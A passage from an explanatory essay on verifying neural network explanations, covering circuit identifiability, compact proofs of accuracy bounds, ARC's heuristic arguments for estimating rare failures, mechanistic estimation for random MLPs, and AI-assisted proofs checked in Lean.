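The repeated terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit with only the first node gives the right answer on every input, and so does a circuit with one x₁ node and one (x₁ XOR x₂) node. The two circuits have no node in common, and removing any node from either one breaks it. Both still give the right answer if the removed nodes take their values from any other input, because those values cancel as well. Yet changing any single node in the full network changes its output, so neither circuit is the whole mechanism. Proving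 that a circuit agrees with the network on all inputs therefore does not solve the identifiability problem.

Similarly, a compact proof establishes a bound on a network's accuracy but doesn't prove the explanation used to construct it. Wu and colleagues require their program to return a valid bound even if the explanation is false, which should only make the bound looser. A short proof with a tight bound is still good evidence for an explanation, because it is hard to see how a badly wrong one could produce it. *Evaluating Explanations*, which shares an author with Wu and colleagues' paper, recommends such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. But a different explanation might yield an equally short proof with an equally tight bound, and running the network on every input gives a perfect bound with no explanation at all.

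The theorem also covers only behaviour that researchers can define exactly, such as picking the largest of four numbers. Nobody has an exact definition of an honest answer.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid accumulating errors is to estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, is developing this idea under the name of heuristic arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, place these between proofs and ordinary interpretability. A heuristic argument follows formal rules, as a proof does, but its conclusion is an estimate that later arguments can revise. It treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For the 100 small errors above, the estimated total would be about 1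 instead of 10.

The method is meant for failures too rare to appear in tests. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an event happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The event's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by trial would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million samples in all. The risk is that the conditions may not be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

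*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) applies heuristic estimators to explanations of neural networks. Given no arguments, an estimator should treat a trained network as a random one and give a high estimate of its loss. Arguments that explain the network's structure should lower that estimate.

The clearest result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average output of such a network without running it. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method approximates the distribution of values in each layer from that of the previous layer, correcting for departures from a normal distribution. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes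 matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. It also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

Training creates structure that this method doesn't track. ARC expects the estimator to need extra "advice" about which departures matter, but hasn't yet worked out how to produce it. ARC also says it needs to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton presents the programme's underlying conjecture that anything that can be estimated by random sampling can be estimated at least as well from a network's structure. If this holds for trained networks, the explanations need not be short enough for a person to follow, and ARC calls the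 understanding it wants "non-human". Accepting longer explanations would partly answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about length, but it would give up the aim of explaining networks to people.

### Proofs written by AI

AI tools have begun to help with this kind of work. Ladner and Althoff used them to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports theorems that came from largely automated research and were also checked in Lean. The theorems give the exact number of attention heads that a one-layer transformer without MLPs needs to compute functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1, such as whether that count is even.

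Those theorems concern what an architecture can compute, not what a trained network does. The paper suggests that they could lead to a test of whether a given number of heads could produce a proposed feature, but nobody has built one. Neither project proves that a language model behaves as a circuit explanation predicts.

AI could well remove the need to write each compact proof by hand. But it would help with accumulating errors only if it found a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues doubt that a short reason always exists.
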